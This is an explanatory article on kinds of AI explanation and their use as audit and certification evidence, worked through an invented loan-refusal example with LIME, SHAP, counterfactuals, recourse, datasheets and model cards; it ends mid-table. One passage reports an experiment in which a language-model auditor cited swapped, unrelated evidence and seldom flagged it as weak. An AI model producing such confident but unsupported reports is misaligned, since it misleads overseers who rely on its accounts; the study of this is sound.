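# Types of explanation for AI systems and their use in audit and certification

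## The kinds of explanation, the people they serve, and the terms of audit

An explanation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is information that helps someone understand what the system does, why it produced a particular output, or how people built, tested and supervised it. Most of the demand for explanations comes from machine learning, where software derives a rule from past examples instead of a person writing it. The trained model can contain millions of numbers that depend on each other, and someone who can see all of them may still not know why one applicant got a loan and another did not. Engineers want explanations so that they can find faults, and people who have lost a loan or a job offer want them so that they can object. Auditors and certifiers have started to ask whether explanations can also serve as evidence. To answer that, they need to establish what an explanation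 can prove, to whom, and under what conditions, which is harder than establishing whether it is helpful.

Engineers already faced this problem around 1980, when they were building expert systems, programs that applied symbolic rules to problems in medicine or geology. These programs could fairly easily be made to print a trace of the rules they had used. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) reports that developers often found the traces hard to interpret, and users could not recognise the reasoning in them at all. Today's neural networks do not provide even a trace of rules, because their internal steps are arithmetic on unnamed numbers. The research field that tries to address this problem is called explainable AI, or XAI.

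### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a small model that has three inputs: yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of euros, and the number of payments missed in the past two years.

score = 50 + income − debt − 10 × missed payments

The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60. Anna earns 30,000 euros, owes 12,000 and has missed one payment. Her score is 50 + 30 − 12 − 10 = 58, so the bank turns her down. Four things could count as an explanation of this decision.

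- A *global explanation* is an account of how a model behaves across all its inputs, or a large part of them. Every thousand euros of income adds a point, every thousand of debt removes one, and every missed payment removes ten.
- A *local explanation* is an account of why a model gave one particular output. Anna's debt took 12 points off her score and her missed payment took off another 10.
- A *counterfactual explanation* is a statement of what would have had to differ in the input for the output to change. The bank would have lent to Anna if she had owed 10,000 euros instead of 12,000.
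- A *documentary explanation* is a structured record of a system's purpose, data, design, tests, limits and governance. The bank keeps a file recording which past loans it used to fit the formula, that nobody checked the formula on self-employed applicants, and who approved it.

A counterfactual explanation is strictly also a local one, since it concerns one output, but it deserves its own name because it reveals so little of the model. In *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) describe this as deliberate, giving the recipient enough to contest the decision or adapt to it but too little to reconstruct the model. One decision can also have several counterfactual explanations. Anna, who was refused a loan, would have got it with an income of 32,000 euros, or with no missed payment. Both statements are true, so a bank that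 sends her only one is choosing which explanation she gets.

The formula above is readable by design. Anyone who can add can follow it from any input to any output, so a printout of it is a complete global explanation. If the bank replaces it with a neural network that takes hundreds of inputs, somebody has to produce the explanation afterwards (*post hoc*, in the literature), often by fitting a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one so that people can read it instead. Researchers commonly call the surrogate itself an explanation. Mittelstadt objects to this in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, because a surrogate is a tool for deriving statements about the original, and those statements hold only in the region where the imitation is good. Nobody needs to ask about the formula's faithfulness, that is, how accurately an explanation reflects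 what the model actually computes, but this is the main question about a surrogate or about the scores that programs such as LIME and SHAP assign to each input.

Mittelstadt also distinguishes a model's functionality, the calculations inside it, from its behaviour, the outputs that others can see. One can explain behaviour without knowing every weight and dependency. An outsider allowed to submit invented applications to the bank and record the answers can learn a lot about the model's behaviour, but nothing certain about its calculations. What an auditor can explain therefore depends partly on how much access the bank gives.

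All of this falls under what Mittelstadt calls *interpretability*, which covers how a model works and how it produced a given output. In the same scheme, *transparency* covers how the people and institutions around the model designed and tested it, and who governs it. Documentary explanations fall under transparency. *Traceability* covers what evidence an investigator would need and whether anyone kept it. If the bank did not store Anna's inputs and the version of the model that scored her, no method can recover the explanation a year later.

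Researchers define these terms differently, though. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, use "transparency" for the amount of information a system provides about its internal workings and training data, which is much closer to Mittelstadt's interpretability. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adds auditability, which is distinct from both transparency and explainability but often confused with them. A contract that requires "transparency" could oblige a supplier to hand over either the weights of a network or a folder of minutes and test reports, depending on which definition the parties had in mind.

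The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), cuts the subject differently. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance for organisations that use AI in decisions about people, distinguishes outcome-based explanations, which clarify one decision, from process-based ones, which show that the organisation followed good practice in designing and running the system. It then lists six types:

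- rationale: the reasons for the decision, in plain language;
- responsibility: who develops and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review;
- data: what data went into the decision, and into training and testing;
- fairness: what the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether this person got equitable treatment;
- safety and performance: how accurate, reliable, secure and robust the system is;
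- impact: what the system may do to the individual and to society.

Nearly every type has both a process side and an outcome side. The exception is responsibility, which the ICO says is strictly about process. For fairness, the process side would be the bank's record of its bias tests, and the outcome side might be a check of whether an applicant like Anna, but of another ethnicity, would have received the same answer. XAI methods are used mostly for the rationale type. The other five types depend heavily on records, so even the best explanation software available would not cover most of the ICO's list.

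### Who asks, and what they want to know

The same refusal raises different questions for different people, and several authors have tried to list who those people are. The ICO names three audiences: staff, people affected by decisions, and auditors or other reviewers. Preece and colleagues identify four communities (developers, theorists, ethicists and users). *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports that the draft transparency standard IEEE P7001 lists five groups, including safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert witnesses. Tomsett and colleagues identify six roles and apply them to a loan much like Anna's. The roles are the system's creators, the bank's counter staff who operate it, the senior employees who set the rule for acting on its output, the applicant, the earlier borrowers whose data trained it, and examiners such as a financial regulator or ombudsman.

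For audit and certification, five audiences are enough.

| Audience | Question about Anna's case | Kind of explanation usually proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Does the model work for sound reasons, and where does it go wrong? | Global, with local ones for single faults |
| Deployer's staff | Should I rely on this score, and what do I tell her? | Local |
| Affected person | Why did the bank refuse me, and what can I change or contest? | Counterfactual or local |
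| Auditor or certifier | Does the system meet the stated criteria, and can I check that for myself? | Documentary, with global and stored local ones |
| Regulator or court | Did the bank act lawfully, towards her and towards others? | Documentary and local |

The right-hand column is a proposal. Researchers who suggest such pairings mostly reason from scenarios, and Tomsett and colleagues call their own model a first draft. Only experiments can show whether a counterfactual explanation helps an applicant or a local explanation helps a loan officer.

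There are also doubts about the table's rows. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that such lists mix up what people know with what they need. Developers supposedly want detail about individual instances because they are experts, but an auditor without that training may want the same detail. The lists also treat roles as fairly fixed, while *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* cites an interview study in which the stakeholders were not cleanly distinct. This seems right, so the table is more useful for sorting questions than for sorting people. For example, a loan officer who appeals a decision on her brother's behalf has the same question as an applicant but also has an insider's knowledge.

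The audiences may also want incompatible things. An applicant wants to know how to get a better score, but a lender may fear that applicants who know this will game the model. Tomsett and colleagues point out that an examiner investigating a past decision needs the original explanation, either stored or regenerated identically. If the examiner also wants to try variations on the case, the system must respond as it would have at the time of the decision, which is expensive if the model keeps learning.

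To serve every audience with one explanation, Preece and colleagues propose a layered "explanation object" that contains the information for all of them and lets each recipient unpack a part. The bottom layer, traceability, ties the explanation to the model's internal states and shows that the system "did the thing right". (Mittelstadt uses the word "traceability" in a different sense.) The middle layer, justification, relates inputs to outputs in terms that mean something to a user. The top layer, assurance, connects the case to policy and gives grounds for confidence in the system more generally. In their example of a wildlife camera, the traceability layer holds a map of the pixels that led to the label "gorilla", the justification layer lists the gorilla-like features among them, and the assurance layer holds test cases showing that the system does not give that label to pictures of humans.

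*Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece, Braines and colleagues, 2019) restates the scheme for military surveillance. Both papers argue from an example, and neither tests the object on readers. The object appeals for audit because its layers are linked. A plain-language reason given to Anna would point to the computation it summarises, and an auditor could follow that link even if Anna never did.

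### From a requirement to a certificate

Certification has a settled vocabulary that covers products, services, people and organisations, and is not specific to AI. *Conformity assessment* (2020), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sets out this vocabulary, and they confirmed the text in 2025. It defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", where a specified requirement is a need or expectation that somebody has stated.

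Audit and certification start with a requirement that someone can test. "Banks should give honest reasons" is too vague to test. A scheme could instead require that each refusal letter name a change that would have reversed the decision, and that at least 98 letters in a random sample of 100 do so correctly. A tester re-enters each of the 100 applications with the change named in the letter and records whether the model approves it. A reviewer then considers whether the sampling and testing were adequate, and somebody decides whether the bank has met the requirement. If it has, a statement of conformity can follow.

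When the bank issues that statement about itself, it is a declaration. Certification requires a third party, independent of the provider and with no interest as a user of the product. A hired consultant does not qualify, because ISO/IEC class an audit by an outsider who works under the company's control as a first-party activity. Accreditation is a third party's formal statement that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. It does not directly assess the bank's model. Under the EU's AI Act, as *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) describes, providers assess some systems themselves, and an accredited "notified body" assesses others.

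Turning law into testable statements takes a lot of work. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) derives 48 sub-requirements and 66 verification activities from 11 high-level requirements. Each step requires a judgement about what the previous wording meant, and much of that meaning can be lost. Under the invented rule for refusal letters, for example, a bank could pass with 100 letters out of 100 and receive an accurate certificate while always naming the change that best suits the bank.

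ISO/IEC defines an audit as gathering information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it meets specified requirements, which must exist before the audit begins. In *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) call what an audit must settle "proof propositions". Fairness is one, and they note that the parties must first agree on its definition. They also separate an audit of the AI system from an audit of the organisation's internal controls. The difference matters to Anna because a bank can have excellent procedures for approving models and still approve a poor one.

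It also matters how long a certificate lasts and how much the auditor took on trust. ISO/IEC provide for surveillance (repeated assessment to keep a statement valid), suspension and withdrawal. These procedures are hard to apply when a bank refits its model every month. On trust, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the developers of the most advanced AI systems, proposes four assurance levels. At the higher levels auditors assume less and verify more, with the eventual aim of ruling out deception as well as error. The same idea applies to banks. An auditor who reads the bank's own test report and one who reruns the tests on the live model may both write "conforms", but the second auditor's statement provides much more assurance.

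### Why an explanation that informs may fail as evidence

A letter explaining a decision to the person it affects has to be short and specific to that person. Mittelstadt draws on the philosophy of science to distinguish a correct explanation, which gets the causes right, from a good one, which also suits the needs and expertise of the person who receives it. Good explanations are selective, because people rarely want every cause of an event and one or two are usually enough. But selection can also make an accurate explanation misleading. In an example that Mittelstadt takes from earlier work, a law school's admissions model depends on ethnicity, entrance exam results and grades, and a single explanation could mention any one of these. An applicant told only about the exam results would receive an accurate explanation but would not learn from it that the model also depends on ethnicity.

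*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) centres on the question of who selects the explanation. In a cooperative setting, such as a team debugging its own model, everyone wants the most revealing explanation available. A loan refusal is adversarial. The bank knows that the applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision, so it has every reason to prefer one that leaves her nothing to contest. The paper concludes that local post-hoc explanations are pointless or even harmful in such settings. This strong conclusion rests on technical claims about how much freedom the bank has in choosing an explanation, but the point about incentives holds without them. Certification is also at least partly adversarial, because the company that supplies the evidence wants the certificate.

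Certifiers may not be ready for this. In early 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts in AI and certification from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Two said that certification so far checks whether evidence matches the requirements of a standard, and that no process exists for checking whether the evidence is correct. This is tolerable for a conventional machine, because the manufacturer's documents normally describe it accurately. But an explanation method can produce a wrong account of a model without anyone intending it. Either the manufacturer must vouch for explanations it cannot fully check, or the certifier must learn to examine how they were produced.

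Some interviewees expected explanations to play a minor role in certification. Others, particularly those who had used XAI successfully to find errors, wanted it included, though often as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. The interviewees came from the researchers' own networks, so the number who held each view would mean little.

*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) shows that an auditor can have plenty of evidence and still misuse it. In the experiment, a small language model wrote audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy. In some conditions it also received readouts from inside a second model that had processed the passage, and in one of these Yoo secretly substituted readouts from a different passage. The reports looked almost the same, citing an average of 9.65 pieces of evidence with the wrong readouts and 10.13 with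 the right ones. Human reviewers rated 39 of the 60 reports in the swapped condition as largely correct about the policy but seriously misusing evidence. Only 3 of those 39 contained any warning that the evidence was weak. The reports were right because the auditor could read the passage, and the explanations they cited were unrelated to it. A reader could not have told from how well supported the reports looked whether the support was real, though a more capable auditor, human or machine, might well catch more of these problems.

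*Explainable AI* (2026) takes the opposing view that explainability is a core instrument for certifying and auditing AI. Certification by performance alone ("trust by performance") leaves it unclear where a model is valid, what hidden biases it has and how it may fail. Adding explanations gives "trust by understanding". The criticism of performance tests is fair, because a model can pass them for bad reasons. But an explanation helps a certifier only if it is faithful, and the certifier needs evidence of that too.

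One modest remedy is to present an explanation of an individual decision on a card that also states the explanation's limitations, as *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes. This would help a reader and give an auditor specific claims to check, but the auditor would still have to check them. Anna can use her letter to decide whether to pay off 2,000 euros, but to use it as evidence, a certifier would also need her stored inputs, the version of the model that scored her, the means to run it again, and the rule by which the bank chose to mention her debt and leave out the missed payment.

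## How each kind of explanation is produced

Suppose the bank replaces the formula that refused Anna with a model fitted to past loans. The model's inputs are income, debt and postcode risk, which is the share of earlier borrowers from the applicant's postcode who failed to repay. The bank standardises each input, so that 0 means average and 1 means one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above average.

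score = 2 × income − 2 × debt − postcode risk

The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0. The average applicant earns 40,000 euros and owes 8,000, and the standard deviations are 10,000 and 4,000. Anna still earns 30,000 and owes 12,000, so her inputs are −1 for income and 1 for debt. Her postcode risk is 0.5. Her score is −2 − 2 − 0.5 = −4.5, so the bank refuses her again.

Postcode contributed little to this refusal, but an auditor will want to know that the model uses it, because Anna cannot easily change her postcode and it may be a proxy for ethnicity. Only some of the methods below would reveal that the model uses postcode.

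In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) collected 30 surveys that together cover more than 100 explanation algorithms. About 91% of the algorithms appear in fewer than ten of the surveys. Most of the technical methods described here are among the few that appear more often.

### Global explanations: weights, plots and imitations

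The weights of this model are a complete global explanation, but interpreting them requires knowing the units. Income and debt have weights of equal size because the bank measures both in standard deviations. When both are measured in euros, a change in debt counts two and a half times as much as the same change in income.

If the bank used a neural network, nobody could read its weights this way, but anyone able to run it could plot its behaviour. A *partial dependence plot* shows how the average output changes with one input. To draw one for income, an analyst takes a sample of applicants, sets everyone's income to the same value, keeps their debt and postcode unchanged, runs the model and averages the scores. She repeats this for other incomes. For Anna's bank the plot is a straight line with slope 2, since debt and postcode average out to zero.

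Partial dependence plots show averages, so they can hide opposite effects in different groups. If extra income raised the score in half of all postcodes and lowered it by the same amount in the other half, the plot for income would be flat, and a reader would conclude that income did not matter. The ICO's *Annexe 3*, a guide to supplementary explanation methods, suggests combining these plots with individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots, which have a separate line for each applicant and would show the two groups. Both kinds of plot can mislead when inputs are correlated. The analyst gives the same high income to everyone in the sample, including people whose debts and address make it implausible, and the training data may not include any such applicants. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots reduce this problem by measuring changes only within narrow bands of the input, but someone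 has to choose the width of the bands.

Other global summaries give one number per input. For *mean absolute attribution*, the analyst uses local explanations to compute how much each input contributed to each applicant's score, then drops the signs and averages across applicants. If the bank's three inputs are normally distributed, the results are about 1.6 for income, 1.6 for debt and 0.8 for postcode. Postcode therefore accounts for a fifth of the total across all applicants, but only a ninth of Anna's score. For *permutation importance*, the analyst shuffles one input among the applicants and measures how much worse the model predicts repayment. An input that moved many scores but had nothing to do with repayment would rank high on mean absolute attribution and at the bottom on permutation importance.

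A surrogate model is meant to give people a set of rules they can read, not only a number. To build one, the analyst runs the bank's model on many applicants and fits a small decision tree to its decisions. The analyst must train the tree on those decisions rather than on whether borrowers repaid, because a tree trained on repayment would be a separate predictor of repayment instead of an imitation of the bank's model.

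The analyst then measures the surrogate's faithfulness (usually called *fidelity* for surrogates), preferably on applicants she did not use to fit it. For decisions, she can count how often the surrogate agrees with the original model. For scores, the ICO suggests R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's squared errors to the total variation in the original scores. A surrogate that reproduces the scores exactly has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts their average has an R² of 0.

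A very simple surrogate for the model at Anna's bank is to lend if income is at least as high as debt, both in standard deviations. If the three inputs are independent and normally distributed, this rule agrees with the real model on 89% of applicants, and the corresponding score, 2 × income − 2 × debt, has an R² of 0.89. The surrogate is easy to read and seems faithful, but it leaves out postcode. It is wrong on the 11% of applicants for whom postcode decided the outcome, so an auditor looking for discrimination by neighbourhood would learn more from its errors than from the rule itself.

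### LIME: an imitation around one applicant

A surrogate can be simple and still accurate if it covers fewer inputs. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) imitates the model around a single input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) sets out the procedure, which for Anna would run as follows.

1. Create many variations on her application by changing the inputs at random.
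2. Run the bank's model on each variation.
3. Give each variation a weight that falls with its distance from Anna, exp(−distance²/σ²), where σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with few inputs, to the weighted results.

In symbols, with f for the bank's model, g for the simple one, π(z) for the weight of variation z and Ω(g) for a penalty on complexity, LIME looks for the g that minimises

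Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

A linear model can match another linear model exactly, so LIME applied directly to the three inputs of Anna's score recovers slopes of 2, −2 and −1. If the analyst keeps the explanation short by allowing only two inputs, it again omits postcode.

LIME's slopes depend heavily on which model output the analyst fits LIME to. Suppose she uses the decisions (lend or refuse) instead of the scores, and a narrow neighbourhood. The closest applicant whom the bank would accept is 1.5 units away from Anna, so nearly every variation with significant weight is a refusal, and all the slopes come out close to zero. For models that output probabilities, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that one can also fit the surrogate to the logit, the unbounded number from which a classifier computes its probability. The logit suits a linear surrogate better, but the slopes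 then describe something further removed from the decision. If Anna's −4.5 were a logit, her probability of approval would be about 1%. An income slope of 2 on the logit would then correspond to a slope of only about 0.02 on the probability, and a reader could take either number for the effect of income.

The commonly used software for tabular data assigns coefficients to ranges of values, such as "income between 25,000 and 35,000 euros" (*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, 2020). For a linear model, these coefficients are still proportional to the true ones. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) analysed a simplified version of LIME mathematically and found that its coefficients are roughly proportional to the model's local slopes, but that even small changes in σ also change their size. The paper advises against reading much into the exact values. The ICO also considers the right choice of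 neighbourhood an unsolved problem.

LIME can still be useful to a developer. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed "Posting" and "Host" among the important words, though neither has anything to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The developer can tell from this that the classifier will fail outside this dataset, whether the coefficient for "Posting" was 0.1 or 0.3.

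### Shapley values: dividing up the score

Anna can use LIME's slope of 2 to see what another unit of income would do for her, but not how much of her −4.5 came from her income. *Shapley values* provide that amount. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on them, with the inputs as players and the model's output as the winnings.

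Let v(S) be the score one would expect for Anna if one knew only the inputs in the set S. With n inputs in total, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. For Anna's income, there are four such sets. The number of inputs in S is |S|, and the fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

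| Inputs already known | Expected score | With income added | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −2 | −2 | 1/3 |
| Debt | −2 | −4 | −2 | 1/6 |
| Postcode | −0.5 | −2.5 | −2 | 1/6 |
| Debt and postcode | −2.5 | −4.5 | −2 | 1/3 |

Income therefore gets −2. The same calculation gives −2 for debt and −0.5 for postcode. The three values add up to −4.5, the difference between Anna's score and the average score of 0. In a linear model with independent inputs, each Shapley value can be calculated directly by multiplying the input's weight by the input's difference from its mean. In more complicated models, the changes in the fourth column differ from row to row, so the formula averages them.

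Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output by adding up one number per input, only Shapley values have three properties. The numbers sum to the output (*local accuracy*), an absent input gets zero (*missingness*), and an input's number never falls when a change to the model makes that input contribute more (*consistency*). They also show that LIME's regression would produce Shapley values with a particular set of weights, but can violate local accuracy or consistency with its usual ones. This is an advantage of SHAP, but the theorem applies only once somebody has defined v, and there is more than one reasonable way to define it.

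Calculating the expected score when only Anna's postcode is known requires filling in her income and debt. *Marginal* Shapley values use incomes and debts from the whole background sample, while *conditional* Shapley values use those of people with postcodes like hers. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the conditional method, then suggest assuming that inputs are independent as a simplification, which turns it into the marginal method. LIME generates its random variations under the same assumption.

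An input that the model doesn't use has a marginal value of 0 but can have a nonzero conditional value. Suppose the bank removes postcode from the model, leaving 2 × income − 2 × debt, and that income and postcode risk have a correlation of −0.6. Anna now scores −4. Her marginal values are −2 for income, −2 for debt and 0 for postcode, and her conditional values are −1.7, −2 and −0.3. Postcode has a nonzero conditional value because someone who knew only Anna's postcode would expect her to have a lower income and therefore a lower score.

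Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither marginal nor conditional Shapley values are better in general. In their tests, one version worked better on credit risk and the other on a problem in biology. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) notes that people once treated the marginal version as merely an easy approximation, but that its guaranteed zero for unused inputs has become an argument for it. However, *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates that when inputs are correlated, the marginal version relies on the model's outputs for combinations outside the training data, where those outputs may mean little. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends marginal values for learning which inputs the model's formula uses and conditional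 ones for finding hidden dependencies. So an auditor checking whether a bank has obeyed a ban on using postcodes should ask for marginal values, while one who suspects that income is working as a proxy for neighbourhood may learn more from conditional ones. If a certificate mentions only "SHAP values", readers can't tell which version the bank used.

The background sample, the group Anna is compared with, is also a choice. So far it has been all applicants. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) reports that the official interpretation of Regulation B, a US credit rule, suggests two comparison groups for picking the main reasons for a refusal, either all applicants or those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The interpretation does not require any single method, according to *Navigating Disagreement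 Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). Suppose the applicants who only just passed have average inputs of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6. Compared with them, Anna's values are −3 for income, −1.6 for debt and +0.1 for postcode. These still add up to −4.5, but income, which had tied with debt, is now clearly the main reason, and her postcode counts slightly in her favour.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) computes credit reasons against applicants in the passing band and acknowledges that the Shapley rule does not determine the choice of reference. It also groups related data fields into six blocks to make the calculation manageable. An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of inputs, which means 64 runs per reference applicant for six blocks and more than a billion for thirty separate inputs. Most software therefore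 approximates, which loses some accuracy. Grouping loses detail that an applicant would need, because a bad value for "revolving credit" does not show whether her balance was too high or her limit too low.

Sovrano and colleagues rate exact SHAP far above LIME. On a 5-point scale, SHAP scores 5 for leaving out irrelevant inputs and 4 for stability, while LIME scores 2 and 1. These ratings are their judgements from the literature, made by revising a first draft from ChatGPT, so they are weaker evidence than tests on models whose workings are known.

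### Counterfactuals: searching for the nearest approval

For a counterfactual explanation, the bank needs to find an applicant who resembles Anna but would get the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turn this into an optimisation problem. If x is the original input, x′ the altered one, f the model, y′ the desired output and d a measure of distance, the task is

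minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired output and the second penalises moving far from the original. The program starts with a small λ, finds the best x′, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. With squared Euclidean distance and a target of 0, λ = 1 moves Anna 1.35 units and brings her score to −0.45. With λ = 10 she moves 1.48 units and scores −0.05. As λ rises, the results approach the point (0, 0, 0), at a distance of 1.5, but her score stays below 0, where the bank refuses, so a careful bank would set the target slightly above 0.

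The point (0, 0, 0) is the average applicant, with an income of 40,000 euros, a debt of 8,000 and an average postcode. It is the closest approved point to Anna, but reaching it requires changing all three inputs at once, which is poor advice to put in a letter. Wachter and colleagues prefer a distance that favours few changes. It adds up the absolute change in each input, after dividing each by the input's median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that extreme values hardly affect. If this spread is the same for all three inputs, one can compare the sums of the changes directly. Moving to (0, 0, 0) gives a total of 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. Raising income alone gives 2.25, a shorter distance. Lowering debt alone also gives 2.25, as does any mixture of the two, so the software or the bank has to break the tie.

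If it picks income, the letter tells Anna that she would have got the loan with an income of 52,500 euros. This is true and she can understand it. But no letter the bank sends on this basis would mention postcode, because closing a gap through postcode always takes twice as large a change as closing it through income or debt. An auditor could read all the letters and find no sign that the model uses postcode.

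Wachter and colleagues write that if the nearest counterfactual changes someone's race, then the decision depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race alone is no evidence that race was irrelevant. They demonstrate this with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, previous grades and an entrance exam. Under the distance measure they recommend, the two black students in their examples would have had an average predicted score if they had been white and had a better exam result. For the three white students, the counterfactuals change only the exam result.

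The results of the same experiment depended heavily on the distance function. With plain Euclidean distance, the search assigned students a race of 0.3 or −0.4, although the only possible values were 0 and 1. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, the search proposed a previous grade average of 8.4 for a student who actually had 2.7. Dividing by a measure of spread removed the absurd grades. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistics to work better than explanations of individual decisions for finding systematic bias, and Anna's bank is a good example of why.

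### What an applicant can actually do

A counterfactual may describe an applicant Anna has no way of becoming. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) therefore restricts the search to changes that a person could make, and defines *recourse* as the ability to reverse a decision through such changes. The analyst first lists the allowed actions for each input (age cannot change, a degree can be gained but not lost, the number of credit cards must be whole) and rates the effort each action takes. A solver then finds the combination that leads to approval with the least effort, or proves that none exists. Repeating the search can produce a *flipset*, a list of alternative changes that would each reverse the decision.

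A proof that no change within an applicant's reach would work can be more informative than a counterfactual. Suppose Anna can raise her income by at most 10,000 euros and pay off at most 4,000 euros of debt, but cannot move. If she does both, her income and debt become average, but her score is 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the bank still refuses her. Only her postcode now keeps her from getting the loan, and the letter about her income did not mention it. With no limit on income, she could always qualify, so whoever sets the limits can create or remove recourse on paper.

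Ustun and colleagues used their method to audit credit models. On data about 30,000 people with credit cards, they strengthened a standard setting that makes a model rely on fewer inputs. Accuracy hardly changed, but some applicants lost all recourse, and those who still had it had to move at least one input by a median of 39 percentiles of the population, up from 20. They traced the lack of recourse to an input that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted, and suggested replacing it with one for recent defaults. In another experiment, they left people under 35 out of the training data. The median shift that young adults needed was then 66 percentiles, compared with 14 when the training data included them. This kind of audit doesn't require checking whether any individual letter is accurate.

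The software needs sensible inputs. One flipset for a 28-year-old included an increase from zero to one in the number of payments that were 60 to 89 days late. Making the listed changes would reverse the model's decision, but no lender would want to recommend a late payment in a letter to an applicant. The proofs also apply only to linear models. For other models, searching a local linear approximation may find a useful action, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

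Another difficulty, raised by Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) in *Algorithmic Recourse*, is that changing one input usually causes others to change. In their example, a bank adds an applicant's salary to five times her savings and lends if the total is at least 225,000 dollars. She earns 75,000 and has saved 25,000. A counterfactual explanation would tell her to earn 100,000 or to save 30,000. But if people save 30% of any extra salary, a salary of 85,000 is enough, because her savings also rise to 28,000. Similarly, if Anna used 2,000 of every extra 10,000 euros to pay off debt, an income of 45,000 would be enough instead of 52,500. But if the better-paid job required her to move to a postcode with a risk of 1, the bank would refuse her again even if she earned 52,500 euros.

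Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual is in general sure to work only if the inputs one changes have no effect on other inputs. They propose searching instead for the *intervention* that takes the least effort, and using a causal model of the applicant's situation to compute its effects on other inputs. But somebody has to supply that model, and their calculation assumes that its equations are fully known and that no hidden common causes are missing from it. A bank will rarely have such a model. Wachter and colleagues had left causal models out for this reason, and also because one use of a counterfactual is to help people spot errors in their data. If the bank mistyped Anna's income, correcting it will not pay off her debt. I think both sides are right about the use they have in mind, so a bank should make clear in a counterfactual letter whether it is offering a check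 on the data or advice.

Barocas and colleagues point out several more problems that better optimisation would not solve. Two lenders with different training data may scale their inputs differently. If a year in the same job counts as much as 5,000 dollars of income at one lender and 10,000 at the other, they would give the same person different advice. An applicant who changes jobs to earn more also loses her length of employment, which the model may use without her having been told. The lender may also have retrained its model by the time she reapplies. Wachter and colleagues have proposed treating a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honour even if the model has changed.

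Barocas and colleagues distinguish the reason for a refusal from advice on how to reverse it. Advice should concentrate on what is easy to change. But someone deciding whether to contest the decision may most need to know about what she cannot change, which a search for easy changes will tend to leave out. The lender also chooses which of the two to provide, and Barocas and colleagues warn that it may choose whichever serves its own interests.

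### Documents and logs

The bank fitted its model only to people who had already received a loan. That is a fact about the data, and probing the model would not reveal it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed recording such facts in a *datasheet*, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. Its questions cover a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. One question is whether the data are a sample of a larger set and, if so, whether anyone checked that the sample is representative. Anna's bank would have to answer that it has no repayment records for the people it refused.

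Gebru and colleagues want people to write datasheets by hand, because datasheets are partly meant to make a dataset's creators think, and they word the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also state that a datasheet is not meant to verify or prove what a dataset contains. Later papers give datasheets a larger role. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would require one before a training dataset enters an organisation's registry, and *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) would add a few questions on security.

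A *model card* does the same job for a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a record of one or two pages with nine sections, and emphasizes reporting performance separately for different groups and combinations of groups. A card for Anna's bank might look like the one below. The approval rates follow from the model if its inputs are independent and normally distributed, and the other details are invented.

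| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model details | Linear score, version 2, by the bank's credit risk team; inputs are income, debt and postcode risk |
| Intended use | Personal loans; not mortgages or business loans |
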